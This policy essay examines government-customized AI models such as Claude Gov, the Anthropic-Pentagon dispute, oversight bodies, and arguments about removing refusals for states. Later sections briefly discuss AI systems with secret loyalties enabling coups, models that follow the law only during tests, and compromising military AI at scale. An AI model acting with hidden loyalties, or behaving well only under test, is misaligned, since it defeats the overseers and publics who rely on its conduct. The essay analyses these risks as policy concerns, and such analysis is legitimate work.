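Anthropic's main advantage was that the Department was already using its model. When the talks broke down, Claude was the only frontier model available on classified networks, and replacing it would take months. The president and Hegseth therefore ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during the transition, even though they had just called it a danger.

The campaign against Iran probably increased the Department's dependence on Anthropic. The court record doesn't show how the military used Claude there, but if Jack Poulson's reporting about Maven is right, the Department was relying on Anthropic in combat while arguing that the company might sabotage its operations.

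Anthropic's position then improved because it built something else the government wanted. On April 7, it announced Project Glasswing, an effort to use its new Mythos model to find and fix security flaws in critical software. It briefed senior officials before the announcement and gave government partners access. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency started using Mythos at about that time. The agency is part of the Department, and the D.C. Circuit had left the Section 4713 designation in force just days earlier. Government lawyers offered Lin no evidence explaining why the government would work so closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

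The government could still do more damage than Anthropic could. Before Lin's first injunction, more than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but by then the injunction was protecting the company.

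The Department also had replacements ready, first xAI and OpenAI and then the rest of the May group, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop it from getting frontier models for the lawful uses it chose. The refusal did delay the Department and deprive it of a model that Hegseth had praised.

Trade groups representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or hearing, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits because most of its income came from elsewhere. A developer that depended on defense contracts might have lost its customers before a judge could rule, and would probably have accepted the Department's terms.

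## Which public bodies oversee government versions

Anthropic cannot see how agencies use Claude Gov, and when it asked a contractor about one operation, the Department held the question against it. Public bodies are therefore the main check on government versions. Many of them can ask what an agency does with a model, but few have a clear right to ask how the developer trained it or which requests the model no longer refuses. None is publicly known to have asked either question.

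An official who reviews how a model is used can discover, some time later, that an analyst had it profile forty Americans, while an official who reviews its training could learn in advance that it would do this for any analyst who asked.

### Directive 3000.09

The main rule on AI in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Contrary to a common belief, it does not require a human "in the loop" for every attack, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on the policy.

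The directive instead requires senior leaders to review some kinds of autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They can demand the design and the test results, so they could ask how a model inside the weapon behaves. Significant software changes, which would include replacing one model with another, also require new testing.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply when Claude Gov summarizes intercepted messages. If a model inside Maven suggests a target and an officer approves the strike, the model is probably not an autonomous weapon, because a person made the selection. Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, pointed out that armed forces already use such software in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that neither law nor policy has dealt adequately with the harm it may do to civilians.

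CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that links sensors, targets and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors a more modest update. The CSIS approach would bring many frontier models under the directive, but senior officials could not personally review every release. They could limit the full review to models that nominate targets, and repeat it only when a new version nominates noticeably different targets.

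Outsiders can't tell how well the existing reviews work. A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so nobody outside the government knows whether a frontier model has ever gone through one. Human approval is also hard to check from outside. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

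The directive is an internal policy, so the Department can rewrite it without Congress. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by September 3 and a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He worried that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident so that a host country would restrict US bases or flights.

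As of early December, the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Department could have issued a replacement without publishing it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the Department must notify Congress of changes within 30 days. It must also send Congress a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

### The national security memorandum and the civilian rules

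A broader set of rules for national security AI lasted less than two years. In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and the White House published a companion framework that bound defense and intelligence agencies. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Agencies had to keep an inventory of other high-impact uses and, for each one, assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it.

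An official following those steps would have had a reason to ask the developer how a government version differed from the public one. But the framework did not specifically require an account of which refusals the developer had removed, and agencies could waive many of its requirements.

NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". In its place, the White House set a few principles and ordered other officials to write the details:

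- The Committee on National Security Systems, a group of agencies that sets security rules for these networks, and the Office of Management and Budget had 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems.
- A classified annex was due in the same period.
- The National Security Agency, acting for the Secretary, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Two White House officials would review the methods before any publication.

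The memorandum bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. These commitments add little where the law sets no limits, and it sets few on analyzing purchased location data. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. That is a fair criticism of the public text, although the testing methods and the new policy could turn out to be stricter.

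Agencies must adopt AI that is "steerable", which the memorandum defines as having internal behavior that can be shaped toward given objectives. The government must be able to direct the models, but this requirement doesn't entitle anyone to learn how the developer has already shaped them.

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Most must also publish an inventory of their AI uses. National security systems are exempt. The White House told officials to make the new national security policy consistent with the civilian rules, but only "to the extent appropriate".

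Even without the exemption, the civilian rules would reveal more about how agencies use a model than about how it was trained. An agency could truthfully report that it had tested a model for intelligence work, found it accurate and assigned a human supervisor, without mentioning that the developer had trained the model to stop refusing to profile political activists.

### Congress

Congress has the strongest powers of any overseer outside the executive branch. Its committees can hold classified hearings, subpoena companies and cut off funding, while individual members can only request information. Committee members and cleared staff could ask Anthropic which refusals it removed, and a committee could compel OpenAI to produce the signed contract that would settle the dispute over "minimal refusal rates".

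On March 23, 2026, Warren (2026) sent Hegseth detailed questions and asked for answers by April 6. She asked how the Department decides what counts as an appropriate level of human judgment, how it checks targets that AI suggests, and whether it analyzes bulk data about Americans. She also asked for the full contract terms it had offered Anthropic and OpenAI. In July she made a broader request that again covered OpenAI's contract, which suggests that the Department hadn't given her everything she asked for in March.

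None of her March questions to Hegseth were about training or refusals. Some of the answers might have revealed something about them indirectly, because OpenAI's contract has a heading about refining "Mission Models". But Hegseth could have fully described every use without saying what the developers had changed. It would be more direct to ask which kinds of requests each government version answers that the public one refuses, who approved the difference, and how the two versions scored on the same tests.

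Warren also complained that the Department had gutted offices that Congress created to prevent and investigate civilian deaths. Those offices could have noticed if strikes planned with AI were going wrong more often, even without knowing anything about the model.

Congress had already legislated on AI models in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. According to LawAI, the act includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, a steering committee on the future of AI, and a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons. The framework could cover refusal settings because it applies to models rather than to particular uses. But the Department writes and applies it, so Congress would have to ask for the results.

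The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its bill for fiscal year 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text would put the directive's review process and its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also spell out what a covered system needs:

- human supervision, with a way to intervene or end the operation
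- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic used to select targets

The Department would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The bill would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose proposals contributed to the text, wanted to ensure people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

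The target records would be especially useful to an investigator. If a model recommended bombing a school, the records might show whether it relied on an old map, ignored the building's protected status or followed a bad instruction. They would not explain why training left the model prone to that mistake, but they would give someone a reason to test the model for it.

The bill does less about domestic surveillance, the other half of the dispute. The Arms Control Association found the bill's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The bill also encourages the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It would rely on the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation for testing, but the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

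The House version is less specific about autonomous weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's draft has one section on updating the Department's policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems and another on a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3, the Washington Sun was still reporting on what lawmakers might add to the final bill. It is uncertain whether the autonomous-weapons text will survive.

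Congress also has some leverage over the command for drones and robots that Hegseth proposed on September 30. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, explained that creating it requires legislation, so lawmakers could demand safeguards in return. But the project's leaders wrote in a November 30 memo, which Vincent obtained, that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Department could probably build much of the command this way, with only its own directive governing the weapons.

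### Inspectors general and other watchdogs

Inspectors general are probably best placed to investigate a government version. Each major agency has one, and those at the Department and the intelligence agencies have staff with security clearances. By law they can see their agency's records, which would include prompts, logs and Claude Gov's risk scores. Many can also subpoena documents from companies, so they could request the developer's training instructions and refusal tests.

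The Secretary can stop an investigation by the Department's inspector general to protect national security, but must explain this to Congress. President Trump dismissed that inspector general and many others in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious. Inspectors general tend to examine whether officials followed the rules, and few rules cover a model's refusals. It is unclear whether any inspector general has examined a government version.

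The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has the narrower job of approving certain surveillance for intelligence purposes. It meets mostly in secret and has reviewed agencies' procedures for searching the messages they collect. It can hold the government to those procedures. In an opinion released in 2023, the court described more than 278,000 improper searches by the FBI, which it knew about because the government had to report violations.

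If an agency used a model to search messages that the court's procedures cover, the judges could ask how it chose its search terms and whether the searches included too many Americans, but they would have no obvious reason to review the model's training data. The judges also have no role in much of the foreign collection that Executive Order 12333 governs or in most purchases of commercial location data, so an agency could avoid the court by running the same analysis on purchased records.

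The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine agency records on counterterrorism programs, including secret ones, and publish its conclusions. Its remit would cover a model that scored travelers for links to terrorists, but not one that drafted cyberattacks on a foreign army. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. Without a quorum, it cannot formally begin new reviews or issue reports.

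Members of the public can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, as The Intercept did to get the prototype agreements. Agencies can withhold classified information and companies' trade secrets, which probably include most descriptions of how a model was changed. Another rule protects some technical information that companies submit for prototype agreements from disclosure for five years. The act applies only to agency records, so it generally does not cover training data or refusal scores that Anthropic keeps on its own computers.

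Public records can still reveal matters to investigate. They brought the phrase "minimal refusal rates" to light, and a congressional committee or an inspector general could now ask for the documents that the public can't get.

### The government as buyer and safety supervisor

Most of these overseers belong to the same government that buys the models. The Department asks for fewer refusals, decides which tests a model must pass and judges the results. The CDAO, which promotes AI throughout the Department, also ran the 2025 awards. NSPM-11 gives two of the main intelligence customers, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence, a leading role in writing the tests.

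The arrangement has some advantages. These officials have clearances and know how the military will use the models. They also have a strong interest in reliability, because a model that misreads a map may get American soldiers killed. A separate regulator might be slow and might know too little about military operations to recognize a dangerous answer.

But the customer's interests differ from the public's when the model puts someone other than the customer at risk. An agency that wants to profile protesters has no reason to fail a model for being too willing to profile them. The January strategy memo, quoted by Rosen, also tells the Department to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Under that instruction, a tester will find it hard to delay a popular model.

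As the buyer, the government can also punish suppliers for their safety rules. NSPM-11 tells agencies to cancel contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including its ban on unapproved changes to models. Exceptions can last up to a year, and agencies must report them to two White House advisers but are not required to tell Congress. A developer that believed its government version was unsafe would therefore risk its contract if it insisted on tightening the safeguards without permission.

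Something similar could happen with public models. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were developing secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas to keep winning federal contracts. A company in that position may say whatever its biggest customer wants to hear, and a government that depends on the company may not want to press it.

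Congress has separated such roles before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until a 1974 law gave regulation to a new agency. In 1983, Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation because it did not trust the military services to judge their own weapons. An equivalent for AI would need cleared staff, a budget that the Department couldn't easily cut, and the right to test government versions alongside public ones.

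### Whether the new accord and the frontier AI bills would help

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

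An auditor working inside a developer could examine what most public bodies can't. Developers probably do much of the work of reducing refusals on their own premises, where an auditor could ask who approved it, which examples the engineers used and what else changed in the model. An auditor without a clearance could not see classified training examples or anything that happened after delivery. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, who may never look at government versions unless the standards require it.

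The accord also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection, half of the companies that agreed in May to supply classified networks. Some of these four mainly provide computing rather than models, but Reflection is a model developer.

Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None was law as of December 4. Whether they would reach government versions depends on a few details:

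- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A government version never goes on public sale, so the bill would have to treat delivery to an agency as a release.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. The regulator might approve a public model and never see the version that a developer later retrained for the Department.
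- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch a developer retrain a model for an agency if their authority covered that work. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A regulator in the Commerce Department would be more independent of the military than the military's own testers, but it would still answer to the president. A bill that exempted national security systems, as the civilian rules do, would leave oversight of government versions unchanged.

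### Employees

The employees who train a government version know the most about its training. They can object internally, refuse the work, resign or speak publicly, and they have leverage because their employers need their skills. An employee protest in 2018 led Google not to renew its contract for analyzing drone footage, but the Department of Defense continued the project with other companies.

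OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. It gave the D.C. Circuit the views of people with technical knowledge and no obvious financial reason to help a competitor.

Employees who find a specific problem commit a crime if they discuss classified work with a journalist. Most staff without clearances will not know how an agency uses the model. Federal law protects defense contractors' employees who report certain abuses to an inspector general or a member of Congress. It is less clear whether this protection covers work under prototype agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. Congress could remove the doubt by naming those agreements in the law.

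### What each overseer can see

The table covers existing overseers and those that the accord or the bills would add.

| Overseer | What it can see | Does this reach training and refusal settings? | What it has done so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Designs and test results for autonomous weapons | Only for a model inside such a weapon | Declined to discuss individual reviews |
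| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Systems under realistic test | It could measure refusals but might not see the training | Unclear whether it has tested a frontier model |
| White House | Whatever the agencies hold | Yes, if it asks | Replaced the 2024 rules and ordered new testing methods |
| Congressional committees | Contracts, classified briefings and company documents, by subpoena if necessary | Yes, if they ask | Drafted rules on autonomous weapons |
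| Individual members of Congress | What the Department chooses to send | Only if the Department volunteers it | Asked about contracts, targeting and surveillance |
| Inspectors general | Agency records, including prompts and logs, and some company documents | Probably, if an inquiry needs it | Unclear whether any has examined a government version |
| Surveillance court | Procedures and reported violations for the surveillance it supervises | Unlikely | Found improper FBI searches, not linked to frontier models |
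| Privacy oversight board | Agency records on counterterrorism programs | Only what agencies hold | Lost its quorum in January 2025 |
| Public-records requesters | Agency records that are neither secret nor commercially confidential | Only traces in contracts | Obtained the redacted prototype agreements |
| Outside auditors under the accord | The developer's internal controls | Possibly, if the standards cover government versions | Companies have until December 31, 2026, to hire them |
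| Proposed Commerce regulator | Advanced models and developers' evaluations | Depends on the final definitions and exemptions | Does not exist yet |
| Developers' employees | The training itself, for those who work on it | Yes, but secrecy limits whom they can tell | Protested, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic |

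## Whether states should get deeper customization than the public

People disagree about deeper customization, in which a developer removes refusals or usage limits for a state but keeps them for everyone else. Few object when an agency pays for secure servers or for a model that understands obscure dialects. Most of the arguments on both sides hold for some agencies and tasks but not others.

### The case for deeper customization

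The argument from legal authority has three premises. A state may lawfully do things that private people may not, such as intercepting messages or bombing an airfield. Public models refuse to help with these things mainly because the people asking have no right to do them. That reason for refusing does not apply when an official has the right.

The weak point in the argument from legal authority is that the law authorizes particular acts. A warrant to search one phone doesn't permit a search of every phone in the city. Retraining is much less precise, because a model that learns to help with interception will help officers with or without a warrant. Legal authority is therefore a better reason to build a model that asks about the warrant than one that has stopped refusing.

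States also have duties that private users lack. Wei and Shu point out that a state remains legally accountable for its military actions even though it relies on companies for models and data systems. If a model withholds an answer during an operation, the military may be unable to work out why but will still have to account for the result. This is a good reason to tell commanders what a model will refuse, but a weaker reason to remove the refusals, because a commander is equally accountable for a strike that a more cautious model would have flagged.

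Checking who a customer is lowers the risk of answering a dangerous question. This supports customization for many kinds of professionals, and working for a state adds little to the case. Developers can verify hospitals, vaccine companies and university laboratories, not only state agencies. If an epidemiologist at the CDC should get a frank answer about a pathogen, so should a university virologist with the same training, safety approvals and research project.

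Public models' refusals of the veterans' questions suggest that some legitimate work is also hard or impossible with those models. This justifies only the customization the work requires. Combat medics who treat blast injuries need a model that will discuss explosives, but not one that will profile journalists. An agency that relies on this argument should be able to name its tasks. The disputed text that The Intercept obtained called for "minimal refusal rates" but described the work only as "national security problem sets".

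The argument from rivalry is that other countries' militaries will have compliant models, so a democracy without them will be at a disadvantage. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that at some level democracies can answer autocratic threats only by matching and outclassing them militarily. He gave this as the reason Anthropic supplies the defense and intelligence agencies of the US and its democratic allies. He profits from those sales, but he also wrote that democracies should avoid any use of AI that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries".

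Rivalry between countries can justify removing a model's refusals about weapons and foreign networks, but it does little to justify removing those that protect a country's own population. Finding flaws in an enemy's air defenses helps a country against its rivals, whereas scoring its citizens for loyalty gives it no advantage over a foreign army.

The remaining argument is that elected governments, not companies, should decide military questions. The Department said in March that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Amodei had accepted the premise in his February 26 statement, writing that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions" (quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

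Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute starts from a similar premise but is not an ally of the Department. She told The Intercept that companies now have power over matters in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations", including both targeting recommendations and the guardrails on a state's military use. Her objection applies to Anthropic's restrictions and OpenAI's red lines. It also applies to a company that removes refusals when a customer asks, because its engineers still choose which ones to remove and how far to go.

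She is right that companies have a weak claim to make these choices, but handing the choices to the Department doesn't make them democratic. Rosen noted that OpenAI and the Department negotiated their safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without oversight from Congress. Voters elect Congress as well as the president, and Congress has never voted on what a government version should refuse. Democratic control requires legislation.

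### The case against it

States can do more harm with a compliant model than private users can, because they can arrest people, seize property and use force. A low rate of misuse among individual analysts offers little protection if senior officials order the misuse. Amodei ranked the actors he worries about by severity, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, non-democratic countries with large data centers third, and AI companies like his own after them. He explained that democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but that AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards.

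People who trust officials with special powers usually do so because the officials answer to courts, legislators and voters. Secrecy weakens that accountability by withholding the information it depends on, and the agencies with the strongest case for fewer refusals also disclose the least. Secrecy is often necessary, and overseers with clearances can still review secret work, but none is publicly known to have asked a developer which refusals it removed.

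A model that doesn't refuse illegal orders also replaces staff who might. Governments that want to break the law have always needed people to help, and those people can object, resign, stall or call a journalist. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to their bosses but not to the law. Unlike an official who follows an illegal order, an AI henchman doesn't risk prosecution, and its main reason to obey the law is to keep its boss out of trouble.

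An illegal plan is generally easier to hide when it needs fewer people. Suppose a plan to monitor opposition politicians needs 50 analysts, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that none of them does is about 8 percent (0.95⁵⁰). If a model does most of the analysts' work and the plan needs only five people, that chance rises to about 77 percent (0.95⁵). These figures are rough because they assume each person decides independently, while real colleagues influence each other.

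Victims could also lose their legal remedies if AI agents replace officials. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a state prisoner who needs daily medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. The warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, to punish the prisoner for disrespecting a guard. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person", the medical staff believed the note, and the state may be immune.

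Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought took this reasoning to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Would-be dictators have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the paper identifies three ways in which AI could reduce that need. Military and government AI systems could be loyal to a single leader, they could have secret loyalties, or a small group could have exclusive access to powerful capabilities such as hacking or strategic planning.

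Current government versions only partly fit this picture. As far as outsiders can tell, Claude Gov differs from public Claude mainly in which requests it carries out and what it knows about intelligence work, and a model that drafts intelligence summaries is not enough to seize a country. The risk will grow as agencies let models operate weapons or break into computers. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the Forethought paper to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. It discusses a scenario in which militaries come to depend on autonomous systems and someone with strong enough hacking tools compromises many of them at once. Anthropic has given several agencies access to Mythos, which is safer than giving it to one, but those agencies all answer to the same president.

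A customized model can also stay in use after the government that ordered it has left office. Claude Gov went into use while President Biden's rules for national security AI were still formally in force, and President Trump has since rescinded them. Rescinding the rules would not have restored any refusal that Anthropic had trained away. Older models lose value as better ones appear, but a model from 2025 is good enough to sort through a list of protesters.

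Opponents of customization have to admit that human staff are an unreliable safeguard, since many officials have carried out illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues are also skeptical of banning AI agents from government. Agents could improve public services, the government may need them to supervise private AI systems, and a country that refuses them may fall behind one that doesn't. Together, the arguments support customization for tasks that an agency can name, with refusals still in place for clearly illegal orders, but not a general reduction in refusals for everyone on a classified network.

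### Whether a supplier's limit is a veto

When Hegseth broke with Anthropic, he accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. According to O'Brien and Toropin, Amodei replied that the two restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A refusal to sell differs from a veto because it leaves the buyer free to carry out its decisions with other tools.

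By that test, Anthropic mostly refused to sell. It could not interrupt a model on the Department's networks, and the administration already knew about its restrictions, having accepted them with the July 2025 agreement, as Rosen noted. The defense contractor Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. A group of former officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, told lawmakers it was a "category error" to use a law against foreign infiltration to punish an American company for keeping its safeguards.

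The closest thing to a veto was the real-time call for an exception that Emil Michael described to the court. A company answering such a call would be deciding whether a particular operation could go ahead, which would put its employee in the chain of command that the Department wanted to protect.

The answer depends on how many suppliers a government has. Suppose each supplier independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing a certain use. A government with one supplier then has a 50 percent chance of going without, and one with eight has about a 0.4 percent chance. Real refusals aren't independent, because developers hire from the same small group of researchers and watch what their competitors do. If all eight refused the same use, they would together have something close to a veto, though no one company would. Even then, the government could train its own model, alter an open-weight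 one or ask Congress to require the service.

The difficulty of switching matters as much. Wei and Shu argue that once staff have built their work around a model, its supplier gains bargaining power merely because it could withdraw the model.

| | Switching is cheap | Switching is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers | An ordinary refusal to sell | A temporary hold over the customer, which ends when it has moved |
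| One supplier | A refusal that hurts, though the customer can go back to its older methods | Close to a veto |

Anthropic's refusal had more force than an ordinary company's would, because Claude was then the only frontier model on the Department's classified networks. The Department reduced its dependence on Claude within three months by signing agreements with eight other companies.

This suggests that, to be fair to both sides, a supplier should be free to refuse new work or new terms but should promise to keep existing services running for a fixed period, perhaps six months. The promise would matter most for a service like OpenAI's, where the company says it runs the filters itself.

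A company that refuses to sell to a government also needs protection from that government, because few companies could afford to lose every agency and contractor at once. Anthropic had some public support, and O'Brien and Toropin reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the break.

### Which governments would qualify

A developer that offers states deeper customization than the public has to decide which states qualify. Amodei's answer in January was the US and its democratic allies. Democracy is an attractive criterion because outsiders can usually tell whether a country holds free elections, and because voters can remove a government that abuses its powers.

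But elections protect only the people who can vote in them. Israel holds competitive elections, but an Israeli intelligence unit stored recordings of huge numbers of calls by Palestinians, most of whom cannot vote in Israel. Rosen observed that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement with the Department prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals, a practice that has worried US allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures about American intelligence. French citizens cannot vote in the United States, so they might reasonably doubt that American elections protect them.

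Elected governments also change. Amodei himself wrote that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. If being a democracy were the only criterion, a country would keep receiving compliant models until it was clearly no longer a democracy, and by then it would be too late to take back the models already delivered.

Amodei proposed a stricter standard in his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Democracies would form a coalition to share chips, AI defenses and economic benefits. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards such as accountability rules for autonomous weapons, and less naturally aligned countries could join once they met the standards. Membership would depend more on a government's conduct than on its type, so autocracies would have a reason to reform and members could exclude a democracy whose conduct got worse.

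The United States would have trouble meeting that standard. Amodei proposes, as one safeguard, closing the loophole that lets agencies buy and analyze Americans' data in bulk, and it is still open. Anthropic therefore supplied Claude Gov to a government that lacked a safeguard its chief executive wants coalition members to have. That doesn't make the sale wrong, since he presented the standards as a goal and the company kept a contractual limit on mass surveillance. But it does mean that developers can't assume their home country is eligible.

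Deciding who would apply the criterion is harder. If developers did, private companies would be making foreign policy, and Khlaaf's objection would apply again. If the US government did, it would be judging itself and would probably favor its friends. Allies already depend on American decisions. Rosen points out that Claude reaches the British Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir. Britain might have to remove Claude if Washington required it, whatever Britain's own record. A coalition could decide jointly, but its members would be reluctant to exclude a powerful member.

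A narrower test would look at agencies instead of countries. Before removing a refusal, a developer could ask whether the agency has a named task that requires the removal, whether the law forbids the most serious abuses, whether someone outside the agency can inspect the model and its logs, and whether a court will hear the people affected. The CDC could pass this test easily for questions about pathogens. An intelligence agency might pass for translating captured manuals and fail for analyzing bulk data about its own country's citizens. The developer could repeat the test before providing each new version, so an agency that weakened its oversight would keep its old model but not get a better one.

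### What each remedy would fix

Legislation would do the most to limit uses that are harmful but legal. In January, Amodei gave the example of a government recording every conversation on public streets, probably without violating the Constitution, and using AI to work out the loyalties of most citizens. A statute could forbid this no matter which company supplied the model, and could also cover agencies that alter open-weight models themselves.

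Amodei's later essay lists several possible laws. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and require the systems that direct them abroad to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal review panel might control an off switch. He would also give anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulatory case, access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. This addresses the gap between government and public versions, and it would help a business owner fighting a fine. It would not help someone who never learns that an agency has profiled her.

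Statutes are slow, as the unfinished effort to close the data loophole shows, and agencies can read them narrowly in secret.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, meaning agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. Earlier writers on automated compliance mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. Agencies would test each agent before giving it a sensitive role and deploy it only if it reached a minimum score. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stressed in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that the tests should include instructions to break the law.

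Training a model to follow the law has a stronger democratic basis than training it on its developer's values, since legislators write the laws and courts settle disputes about their meaning. It also fits the Department's own position. An agency that demands a model for "any lawful use" can't easily object if the model refuses only unlawful uses.

But the Department would object to the model making that judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having a model predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court, and when they do, courts can disagree, as the two that reviewed the government's treatment of Anthropic did. The president can also issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and the article leaves open whether Congress could require models to disregard one. If models deferred to courts instead, a single district judge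 could change the behavior of every law-following model in the government with one ruling.

Limiting refusals to clearly illegal orders would avoid most of these problems. American service members must likewise obey lawful orders but refuse plainly criminal ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. For a real constitutional crisis in which the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion from the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* that military models could stay out of it and leave the matter to human soldiers.

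Other difficulties would remain:

- A model can't tell whether an officer is lying about having a warrant unless it can check the court's records.
- A model might follow the law only during tests. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, found precedents in existing law for giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, but questioned whether developers can build lasting legal compliance into a model.
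- The proposal is about AI agents, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes as systems that plan independently and take actions directly. A chatbot that only answers questions can help an official break the law without breaking it itself, so the rule would have to cover assistance too.

The proposal would also leave legal abuses alone. If buying location data is lawful, a law-following model will analyze it.

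The easiest remedy would be for developers to publish a description of each government version. It could cover what Congress would otherwise have to ask for, above all a list of the requests that only this version answers. An enemy would learn almost nothing from an entry like "Answers questions about the construction of explosive devices for bomb-disposal staff," while Congress would learn a lot if the list included "Profiles US residents by political activity." A description can't stop an abuse, and a developer might leave out the embarrassing parts, but without one, outsiders don't know what to ask about.

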